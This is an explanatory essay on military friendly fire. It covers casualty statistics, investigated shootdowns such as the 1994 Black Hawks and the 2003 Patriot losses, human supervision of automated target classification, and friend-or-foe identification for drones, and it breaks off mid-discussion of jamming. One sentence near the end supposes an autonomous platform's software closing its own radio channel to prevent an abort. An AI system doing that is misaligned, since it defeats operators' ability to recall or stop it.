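The 24 percent figure caused alarm because military writers had long used 2 percent as a rule of thumb. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that this rule was almost certainly too low. In the Second World War, army doctor James Hopkins recorded the cause of every casualty in his battalion on New Georgia and in Burma. Friendly fire, including weapons accidents, caused 16 percent of the deaths. The share was about 15 percent in a survey of two divisions on Bougainville in 1944, and 24 percent among the 91 dead who were autopsied there.

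For Vietnam, Army researchers looked at the type of weapon that caused each wound. Four types, including the M16 rifle and the Claymore mine, were almost certainly used by American or allied troops, and those four alone caused 11 percent of the US casualties in the survey. Each of these studies covers only certain units, so none gives a rate for a whole war, but the rates in them are all several times higher than the rule of thumb.

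Older counts were low mainly because nobody could tell who had fired which shot. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells containing green dye, the colour that another American cruiser used to mark its splashes. Without the dye, the crew would probably have blamed the Japanese. In 1991 only American tanks fired depleted-uranium rounds, which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit. Tests for that trace revealed cases that might otherwise have been recorded as enemy fire.

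Fratricide rates also depend on the definition used. The US Army's training command counts an incident as fratricide only if someone deliberately fired, believing the target was hostile. Under that definition, Hopkins's figure falls from 16 percent to 13. The 35 deaths of 1991 include seven Marines killed by a missile that malfunctioned in flight and a soldier killed by an artillery round that burst too early. Without those eight, the count is 27, or about 18 percent of battle deaths.

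The 35 deaths are also all American, so a rate based on them leaves out the nine British soldiers that US attack aircraft killed in the same war.

### Why the percentage misleads

If friendly fire kills F soldiers and everything else in battle kills E, the usual rate is

F / (F + E)

In 1991, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and the enemy killed 113, so friendly fire caused 24 percent of the deaths. If the Iraqis had fought better and killed 1,000, the rate would have been 3.4 percent, although American gunners would have been just as careless. An army whose only loss is one soldier killed by a comrade has a rate of 100 percent.

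Some analysts prefer to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy deaths. Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers in 1991, so the 35 friendly-fire deaths equal less than 0.2 percent of Iraq's losses. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks this comparison suits a war between equals, in which relative losses help decide who wins. When the outcome is hardly in doubt, it argues, a government should care most about what is killing its own troops.

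The friendly-fire rate was lower in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than in 1991. A preliminary analysis attributed about 11 percent of 115 US battle deaths to friendly fire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*. That is about 13 deaths, with about 102 from other causes. The number of deaths from other causes was close to its 1991 value, so the lower percentage reflects a real fall in friendly-fire deaths if the preliminary count held up.

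Friendly-fire death rates are a poor guide to the danger for aircraft. All 35 friendly-fire deaths in 1991 were from attacks on ground targets, and friendly fire brought down no aircraft. The coalition controlled the air so completely that it could set very restrictive rules about when to shoot. Some critics alleged that these rules let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, though the Pentagon believed a surface-to-air missile had hit it. Rules that are too strict can lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire.

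### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and several civilians over northern Iraq, where a coalition was enforcing a ban on Iraqi flights. The pilots of two American F-15 fighters mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

The F-15 pilots said they had tried to identify the helicopters electronically and failed. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the pilots twice reported this failure to an AWACS, a large radar aircraft controlling flights in the area. The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawk helicopters were in the area but did not tell the fighter pilots.

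The pilots then had to identify the helicopters by eye. Each made one pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see any markings. The lead pilot decided they were Hinds. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him.

The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the failed electronic identification on the Black Hawks, which were using the wrong code for the area. GAO found that this explanation was wrong and that the board had overlooked a safeguard. A command team aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack, and standing orders required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to that team. The F-15 pilots did not report the helicopters to the team, although the operation's director of flying had repeated the requirement about a week earlier.

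Officials from the operation told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency to engage, so time pressure doesn't explain the decision. One simple remedy was to start including the Black Hawks' flight times in the daily flight orders.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery, 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery challenged the aircraft, got no reply, and fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

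*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 identification system before the engines started, and it worked. But the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times and had no reason to think anything was wrong, so the crew did not know to follow the procedure for returning with a failed transponder.

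Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that could have served as a second check, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which may have made the codes harder to obtain. The lack of equipment also limited the crew's picture of the aircraft around them.

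The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

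The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules. The Ministry of Defence agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed both the rules and the transponder among eight contributory factors. It also concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot.

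### A missile that was not there

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could select a target but not fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

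Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," to prepare for a possible engagement. But the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the predicted meeting point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for a missile, but it found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

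On this account, nobody decided that the F/A-18 was hostile, and Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit. Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), instead describes the jet itself as misclassified as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for any remedy. A friendly reply from the jet's transponder might have corrected the label if the computer was tracking the jet, but if it was tracking interference, even a perfectly working transponder might have cast no doubt on the false track.

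An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because, it said, there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. The family waited more than 20 months for the military to release its findings, according to a *Washington Post* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". The board was not surprised, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters.

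### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea (just before midnight GMT on 21 December), the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation found rapid missteps that night and a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

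The ships had entered the Red Sea seven days before the shootdown and had launched their first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, just hours before it. The Houthis replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew therefore had good reason to expect missiles while friendly jets were in the air.

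USS Gettysburg had equipment for identifying the friendly F/A-18s it fired on, but the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which of its functions were working. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* says that reports of failures had not reached the decision-makers in a usable form, and that sailors relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage shortly before the incident, while a helicopter landed on deck.

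In the summary reproduced by Seawaves, the Navy blames this loss on too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake) on the cruiser. Unlike the 2003 losses, this one did not begin with a computer labelling the aircraft as a missile, at least in the published summaries.

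The captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and the team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain a clear picture. According to a news report reposted by Ubiratã Online, the investigation judged the decisions to shoot wrong on the "totality of information available" to him, but recognised that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. By the time commanders saw the mistake coming, it was too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for warning of possible friendly fire.

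### The losses of 2026

Much less public evidence is available about two incidents in the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, includes them in a list of the war's aircraft losses. The list does not show what the jets' transponders sent, whether the shooter received it, or what else the shooter knew.

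On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected. On 5 December, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that investigators suspected friendly fire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes Central Command's statement on 6 December as the American military's first public explanation.

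The preliminary official finding attributes the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and adds that Iran had just launched several drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces. The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation had begun. Slayton reported that it was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. Several news outlets said that an uncrewed boat had rescued the pilot.

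Central Command's phrase "incorrect targeting" attracted attention because it avoids the usual term, "friendly fire", which the Navy used in the heading of its summary of the *Gettysburg* case a year earlier. One preliminary statement doesn't establish a new official term, and the wording may simply be cautious. It could describe a pilot mistaking the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft, or a missile that was fired at a drone but locked onto the F-16 instead. These failures would need different remedies, as the two Patriot cases show.

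### What a perfect transponder would have prevented

The table separates faults in equipment from faults in how people used it, and adds what evidence there was that the target was friendly.

| Loss | Technical failure | Procedural failure | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Electronic identification failed | AWACS crew gave no warning; pilots did not report to the command team | AWACS crew knew of the helicopters; wingman was unsure |
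| Tornado, 2003 | Hidden transponder fault; missing communications equipment | Missile criteria too broad; no Mode 1 codes | A wider air picture existed but did not reach the battery |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Launchers made ready in automatic mode | Enough to abort, according to the Army board; Hawley disagrees |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Unreliable identification functions; reduced radar coverage | Little joint training; weak backup | Enough to make the shots wrong, according to the investigation |
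| F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| F-16, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

In the Black Hawk and Tornado cases, the evidence never reached the person who fired, although people often blame such incidents on somebody ignoring it. In the Black Hawk case, this happened even though the AWACS crew was in radio contact with the F-15 pilots and the wingman was flying beside his leader.

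If every friendly aircraft had answered every challenge correctly and the shooter had received every answer, the Tornado would have survived, as the British inquiry found. The Black Hawks probably would have too, since the pilots who shot them down looked for an electronic reply before relying on their eyes. The *Gettysburg* case is less certain. A perfect exchange might have stopped the shots, but a better transponder on the jet alone would have helped little if the weakness lay in the ship's equipment. Correct replies, even if received, probably would not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003 if Hawley's later account is right.

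That is one to three of the four incidents with published investigations. Four famous cases are too few to estimate a percentage for friendly fire in general, and nobody keeps a comparable list of cases in which a transponder failed but the crew held fire.

Evidence from ground combat suggests that misidentification is often a smaller problem than poor coordination. A US Army review of 58 direct-fire friendly-fire incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam attributed 26 percent mainly to misidentified targets and 45 percent to poor coordination. A RAND study examined 18 cases of friendly fire at the Army's National Training Center in California, where vehicles shoot at each other with lasers. In half of the cases, the shooter only needed to know where the neighbouring unit was. In another third, the shooter needed to know the position of a single stray vehicle. Only the remaining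 sixth, in which friend and enemy were close together, required an IFF device.

Most friendly-fire incidents are the end of a chain of errors, and breaking any link prevents the shot. A compass that keeps a tank out of the wrong valley can save it, and so can a transponder that identifies it once it is there. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, reports a simulation of land combat in which either perfect IFF or perfect knowledge of where everybody was eliminated friendly fire. One manufacturer can therefore truthfully promise to prevent 75 percent of incidents with better radios while another promises 75 percent with better transponders, because most of the incidents they would prevent are the same ones.

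### Automated classification under human supervision

The Patriot losses are the best-documented case of people supervising a machine that chooses targets. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected would have been a warhead, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners, returning bombers and its own side's fighters also fly.

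Early studies that Hawley worked on recommended against using automatic mode for aircraft, as did the Army's first instructions. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Confidence in the automatic mode grew after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified the objects it detected. According to Hawley's 2007 report, operator training did not cover this, and the culture of the Patriot units encouraged crews to trust the system without question.

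In one month of 2003, American Patriot units made 11 engagements. Nine were against real ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties that month, so the batteries shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny chance of error each time would eventually kill somebody.

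The nine successes were all against ballistic missiles, so they provide little evidence of how far a crew should have trusted the warning it got about the Tornado. The Tornado was the only target that American Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile in the campaign. A crew could therefore have seen the system identify ballistic missiles correctly every time and still have had no evidence that it could reliably identify anti-radiation missiles.

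How much a human supervisor helps depends on how often the supervisor catches the machine's mistakes:

P(wrongful shot) = P(machine is wrong) × P(human approves | machine is wrong)

If the machine misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000, it will produce about four false targets in 41,000 flights. A supervisor who approves half of them reduces the wrongful shots to two, but one who approves 95 percent prevents only about one wrongful shot every five campaigns of that size. The approval rate tends to be high when the supervisor sees only what the machine displays. The crew that shot down the Tornado was close to that position, with one minute to act on a symbol and a missing reply that the computer had already counted against the aircraft.

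People are also bad at supervising automated systems. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. An operator who has watched a screen for hours without incident is slow to notice something odd and slower to work out what is happening. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the regulations on human control.

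Patriot did protect its assigned areas from every ballistic missile that threatened them, and the Defense Science Board called its missile defence a substantial success. After the second loss, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often left crews too little time to ask. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. In a mass attack, a crew that checks every target may be overwhelmed.

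The board recommended more operator control, and the Army changed the software and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before becoming experts. During tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

Giving the decision back to people would not have been enough by itself. The F-15 pilots in 1994 fully controlled their weapons, had time, and looked at the helicopters themselves. But they had only the information from a hurried glance, while people who knew more were listening on the radio.

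## Telling friendly drones from hostile ones

Every aircraft in the losses described so far had a pilot, and most had a transponder and a scheduled flight. Many small drones have none of these. *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones* (Trevithick, 2024) reports a talk at a US Marine Corps exposition in May 2024, in which Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden asked how the Corps could put thousands of them in the sky without telling anybody, especially the air defence crews on the ground. He said the Corps was still very early in its efforts to solve the problem.

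### Why the older arrangement doesn't fit

Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Someone has to load a key into every Mode 5 transponder. If each drone carried one and loading took a minute, 200,000 drones a month would require about 110 hours of work a day, and most of those drones would not return.

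Identification equipment also shortens a small drone's flight because it adds weight and draws power. If the rotors stay the same, the power a quadcopter needs to hover rises roughly with its mass to the power of 1.5. A 90-gram transponder makes a 900-gram quadcopter 10 percent heavier, so it needs about 15 percent more power and flies for about 13 percent less time, not counting the power the transponder itself draws. On a five-kilogram quadcopter, the same added weight would reduce flight time by less than 3 percent.

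An attack drone carries its coded equipment towards the enemy and may land there intact if it fails to explode, whereas crewed aircraft usually bring theirs home. If every drone uses the same secret key, one dud could let the enemy answer any challenge until the key changes. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage, but then every gun crew needs a list of all the keys, which the enemy can also capture.

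With public-key cryptography, the interrogator doesn't need a list of secrets. The drone signs the challenge with a private key, and the interrogator checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to forge a reply. But a compact digital signature takes about 512 bits, compared with four bits for a Mode 4 reply, so the drone has to transmit for longer, which makes its signal easier for the enemy to detect or jam.

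Drones also belong to many small units that don't share a flight plan. A pilot can tell the neighbouring unit where a drone is, but Trevithick expects identification to become harder as drones rely less on control links. Pruden raised the case of a cargo drone that flies itself and leaves its route. It would need a way to warn friendly gunners, who may have only seconds to decide whether to fire.

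### Friendly drones under fire

In late February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* had just joined a European Union mission protecting ships in the Red Sea from the Houthis when its radar picked up an unidentified drone. The crew tried the identification call procedure without result, contacted allied ships and aircraft, and then fired two long-range missiles. Both missed because of a fault in one of the frigate's radar systems, according to a German parliamentary briefing quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire*.

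The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper. A US official confirmed that it was undamaged and had continued its mission, as Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, reports. Its transponder was reportedly off. (The sources disagree on the date, which they put anywhere from 24 to 27 February.)

A transponder reply would probably have prevented the shots, since the crew was looking for one, and a phone call might have too. Bruxelles2 (2024) reports a German official's complaint that nobody had told allied operations centres about the flight, and adds that 15 merchant ships were in the area. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* cites a *Der Spiegel* report that the Reaper belonged to a separate counter-terrorism operation. The American and European task forces in the area apparently had no common command.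 marineforum hints that American ships sometimes withhold their data picture from allies outside a small intelligence-sharing group, but doesn't establish that this happened here.

The Reaper's behaviour should have raised some doubt that it was hostile, because it was flying at less than 500 kilometres an hour and passing the frigate, not heading for it. But the crew had reason to be afraid, and the *Hessen* shot down two real Houthi drones at close range on 27 February.

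Israel's losses seem to be much more frequent. Pruden said that 40 percent of the drones Israel had knocked out were its own. He gave no period or place, though he implied that the figure came from recent operations, especially in Gaza. The figure does not show how risky it was to fly an Israeli drone, because it does not account for how many flights Israel made. Like the American percentage from 1991, it also depends on how active the enemy was.

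Israel admitted in 2021 that an Iron Dome missile battery had shot down an Israeli Skylark surveillance drone during fighting over Gaza. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* reports that the cause is unclear, but that much of the system is automated and that it once launched many interceptors after mistaking machine-gun fire for rockets.

Friendly fire accounted for "up to 50%" of Ukraine's downed drones before an identification system was introduced, according to the system's developers, cited in The Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. The figure includes drones lost to Ukrainian jamming as well as to air defences and interceptors. "Up to" suggests a worst case, not an average, and the developers had an interest in showing that the problem was large.

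### Tower 22

The opposite error is to let a hostile drone through. The best-known example is the attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, where a drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people on 28 January 2024. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites two anonymous US officials, who said a day later that nobody tried to shoot the drone down because the crew might have confused it with an American one returning at the same time.

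The Army's full investigation gives little support to this explanation. *The Washington Post* obtained part of the report, and Stars and Stripes (2025) published the Post's account. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team was following the American drone as it finished its flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the radar, approaching from the south, but the team and a powerful surveillance camera kept tracking the American drone. The explosion came at 5:35.

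The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter. So the American drone seems to have distracted the crew rather than made them mistake the attacker for a friendly drone. A better transponder on the American drone would have made little difference, because the crew already knew whose it was.

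The investigators thought the militants might have timed the attack to coincide with the landing. They also found that the night shift was exhausted, training was poor, and the radars could not classify an object as a drone. Four months earlier, Tower 22's higher headquarters had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down. It also refused a request for a better radar.

The crew had only electronic countermeasures, so they might not have stopped the drone even if they had identified it. But they had about four minutes to order the people sleeping on the base to take cover. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, so the public evidence is incomplete.

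The Israeli and Ukrainian percentages count friendly drones shot down but not hostile drones that got through, so gunners can improve the percentages by holding fire more often.

### Forty-three shots at Borris

A gunner may also mistake something other than a drone for a hostile drone. On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers guarding Ukrainian trainees at the Borris camp fired 43 shots at what they took to be drones. People had reported drones over the camp on previous nights, and soldiers had fired nine shots at some of them and missed, according to Grimnes (2026), in *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer*.

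A passenger plane from the Norwegian airline Widerøe also flew over the camp that evening. The Danish military originally said that the soldiers fired at 8:20 p.m., well after the plane had passed. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) describes contrary evidence found by the broadcaster TV2. Villagers had heard the shots earlier, and one sent a message at 8:09 p.m. saying that someone had just shot at a plane. Flight-tracking data showed the plane over the camp between 8:06 and 8:07.

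On 1 October 2026 the army's chief, Major General Peter Boysen, conceded that the soldiers had fired between 8:06 and 8:08, but said they had fired in a completely different direction from the airliner. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) reports that the army had reached the same timing before its first report in November 2025, which still gave 8:20. The new report doesn't explain why.

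The army's strongest argument is that the plane was out of range. It says the ammunition could reach a height of about 1,900 metres, while the plane was at 2,100 metres and never came closer than about 2,700 metres to the soldiers. (sUAS News gives the plane's height as 2,800 metres, which would put it even further out of reach.) These figures are good evidence that the shots could not have hit the plane, but much weaker evidence that nobody aimed at it, because a soldier who mistook it for a nearby drone would also have misjudged the distance.

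That mistake is easy to make at night. An airliner with a wingspan of about 28 metres, seen from 2,700 metres, looks as wide as a one-metre drone less than 100 metres away. The soldiers say they are certain they shot at drones. The army says they fired at one or more flying objects that were "probably" drones, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026). In Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves*, the Danish researcher Rasmus Dahlberg goes further, arguing that without evidence it is possible that there were no hostile drones over Denmark at all that autumn.

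The airliner was visible in ordinary flight-tracking data, which TV2 could still check months later. If the soldiers had seen that data in time, they could at least have ruled out one set of lights.

### Transponders small enough for a drone

Manufacturers have tried to shrink the existing equipment. Sagetech Avionics, an American company, sells a "micro" transponder for small drones that uses Mode 5, the encrypted NATO standard. Shephard Media's *Certified Identify Friend or Foe Capability Expands the Use of Drones*, which Sagetech sponsored, calls the transponder the first of its kind to receive US Defense Department certification.

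Certification is useful because NATO forces that already have Mode 5 interrogators need no new ground equipment. But an enemy can still jam the exchange, and a drone with its transponder off will not reply, just as the Reaper did not. Captured transponders are also a bigger worry with attack drones than with fighters, because the enemy will recover more of the drones.

Russia has taken a similar approach. In April 2025 Rosel, part of the state-owned group Rostec, announced a drone identifier that answers the same ground stations as Russian military aircraft do. According to Rostec (2025), it weighs at most 90 grams and works up to 100 kilometres from the interrogator and at altitudes of up to five kilometres. Testing began on a surveying drone. DefenseMirror's *Rostec Begins Testing ‘Friend or Foe’ System for Drones* reports that at that point the device had passed tests for electromagnetic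 compatibility with the drones carrying it but had not yet been flight-tested, so the stated range was still a manufacturer's claim.

Geometry alone limits that range for low-flying drones. The radio horizon in kilometres is approximately

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With an interrogator on a ten-metre mast, a drone at 100 metres drops below the horizon about 54 kilometres away, and one at 30 metres at about 36. To answer from 100 kilometres, the drone would have to fly at about 450 metres, where enemy radar can see it more easily.

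Rostec's announcement gives no price and doesn't cover jamming or capture. Because the drones answer the same stations as crewed aircraft, capture could be a serious problem if both use the same secret keys. Whether they do depends on how Rosel manages the keys.

### UA DroneID and the shared map

The volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka and the security company Cossack Labs built Ukraine's UA DroneID system with support from two ministries. They launched it in 2023 and tested it along the whole front that year. Before then, units often coordinated their flights in chat groups.

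A diagram by Cossack Labs shows two ways of identifying a drone. In one, an interrogator sends the message "Introduce yourself" directly to the drone, and a module on board answers with its tag. In the other, the ground station sends the drone's identity, position and flight data through a gateway to a central service. Military software can then display the drone on a map. Direction-finders also supply positions. A local cache stores position and identification data, which should help when the connection to the central service fails.

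Ukrainian drone crews mark Russian positions on a digital map that units share, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute. The map is part of DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Adding friendly drones to such a map lets a gun crew check whether a track is expected before challenging it. This addresses poor coordination, which caused more friendly fire in past ground wars than misidentification did.

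A map can mislabel drones when their positions are out of date. A drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 200 metres in ten seconds, far enough for its label to end up on a hostile drone nearby. If jamming cuts the data link or corrupts satellite navigation, the position may be old or wrong. Cossack Labs' *Cybersecurity for autonomous systems in contested environments* describes UA DroneID as made for degraded and hostile networks, but this describes its intended use rather than its performance in tests.

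The developers say friendly fire fell by about 90 percent after the rollout. If friendly fire had accounted for 50 of every 100 downed Ukrainian drones, such a fall would leave five, or 9 percent of the new total of 55. But the figure was published without a method, so it could refer to all losses or to losses per flight. It also doesn't show how much of the fall came from the coded replies and how much from the map. Some of the fall may have come from gunners becoming more hesitant, which would have let more Russian drones through.

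By the autumn of 2025, more than 15 manufacturers had integrated the system, while the Australian Army Research Centre counted more than 500 Ukrainian companies making first-person-view drones that year. Those manufacturers may include some of the largest, so the system could cover a much larger share of drones than of companies.

Suppose that half the drones over a sector are friendly, that 30 percent of those have a module, and that the modules reply 95 percent of the time. A silent drone then has a 42 percent chance of being friendly, compared with 5 percent if every friendly drone had a module, so a gunner can learn almost nothing from silence. Drones without modules could be in more danger during a partial rollout than before it if gunners trust the system too much.

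The developers listed physical protection of captured modules among their next steps, so in 2025 this was still unfinished.

### Recognising a drone without a coded reply

Optical identification adds no weight to the drone and works when the radio doesn't. Its main limitation is resolution. At a distance of 500 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view covers a width of about 580 metres, so if its image is 3,840 pixels wide, a drone 35 centimetres across fills about two pixels. Zooming in to a two-degree view increases that to nearly 80 pixels, enough to show the drone's shape. But the image then covers a strip only 17 metres wide, so somebody has to point the camera at the right place, and at Tower 22 it was pointing at the wrong drone.

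Even a sharp picture of a drone may mislead viewers about which side it belongs to. Sagetech's chief executive, Tom Furey, says in the Shephard Media article that many enemy drones can now mimic friendly ones. Sagetech sells transponders, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible because an enemy can copy painted markings from the first drone it captures.

A radio's physical fingerprint is harder to copy than a digital certificate. Manufacturing flaws cause slight differences between two radios of the same model, and between the motion sensors in two drones. *Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of flaw to detect a drone that presents a stolen certificate.

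In the SecureLink system, a drone first sends its identity and certificate to a ground station over Wi-Fi. If these pass, the station extracts small phase errors from the radio signal and collects readings from the drone's accelerometer, barometer and other sensors. It compares these measurements with those of the drone registered under that identity. A neural network combines the measurements, and a second algorithm estimates whether they come from a drone that is new to the system. The check takes about 15 milliseconds and requires six extra data frames but no added hardware.

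The researchers tested the system on 22 drones, 20 of them the same small DJI model. Accuracy was 98.61 percent when all the drones were known and 97.54 percent when two unknown impostors were included. In the test with impostors, the system rejected 96.95 percent of their attempts, so about three in 100 succeeded.

These are good results for a second check on a certificate, but the setting differs greatly from an air defence battery's. The owner must record every drone's fingerprint in advance, which is a large task for a force that loses thousands a week. Jamming that blocks the Wi-Fi data also blocks the fingerprint, and a drone flying in radio silence doesn't transmit one. The method also can't detect an enemy who repairs a captured drone and flies it with its original radio and sensors.

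### Who can read the answer

Mode 5 transponders serve allies as well as the owner, provided that the allies have compatible equipment and current keys. Germany could benefit, but in the *Hessen* incident the transponder was off. A 2025 proposal, *Instant friend or foe identification for stealth devices*, aims to let drones from different countries recognise each other without any earlier contact, while cheap civilian drones relay their messages to hide the valuable drones' positions. That would suit a coalition assembled at short notice. But a gunner needs to link a reply to a position to know which track is friendly, and the proposal deliberately prevents this.

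Cossack Labs' *What is UA DroneID?* lists Ukraine's armed forces, the rest of its defence sector, and drone manufacturers as the beneficiaries. According to ITC.ua, DELTA lets Ukrainian forces share information with allies if necessary, so the map can reach beyond these groups. Khomenko's *Russia Integrates Identification Friend-or-Foe Technology Into Battlefield Drones* notes that NATO members have received briefings on UA DroneID, but briefings don't equip allied ships with interrogators.

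Rosel's identifier may help civilians who own farming and surveying drones. Rostec says it can be fitted to these drones, which would make their owners less likely to lose them to Russian air defences. It does not help a foreign crew without a Russian interrogator. SecureLink is even more limited, because only the drone's own ground station can run the check.

The officer on a merchant ship in the Black Sea could not use any of these coded systems. A camera might show the officer what type of drone was approaching, but not who had sent it. Civil Remote ID broadcasts a drone's identity to anyone nearby with a suitable receiver, which is what a military operator wants to avoid. All of these systems identify the drone to others, so they don't help it recognise a medic or a surrendering soldier.

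## How an autonomous platform falls silent

An autonomous platform can answer a challenge or obey a recall only while its radios are working and switched on. It may be out of contact because jamming, terrain or a fault has broken the link, because its operator has ordered silence, or because its designers built it to work without a link. In theory, its own software could also close the channel to prevent an abort. A more robust radio may overcome jamming, but it won't help if the operator has switched it off.

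### How a link breaks

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the drone's receiver uses. Whether the operator's commands get through depends largely on how strong the two signals are when they reach the drone. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the ratio of jamming to signal is

J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (ds / dj)²

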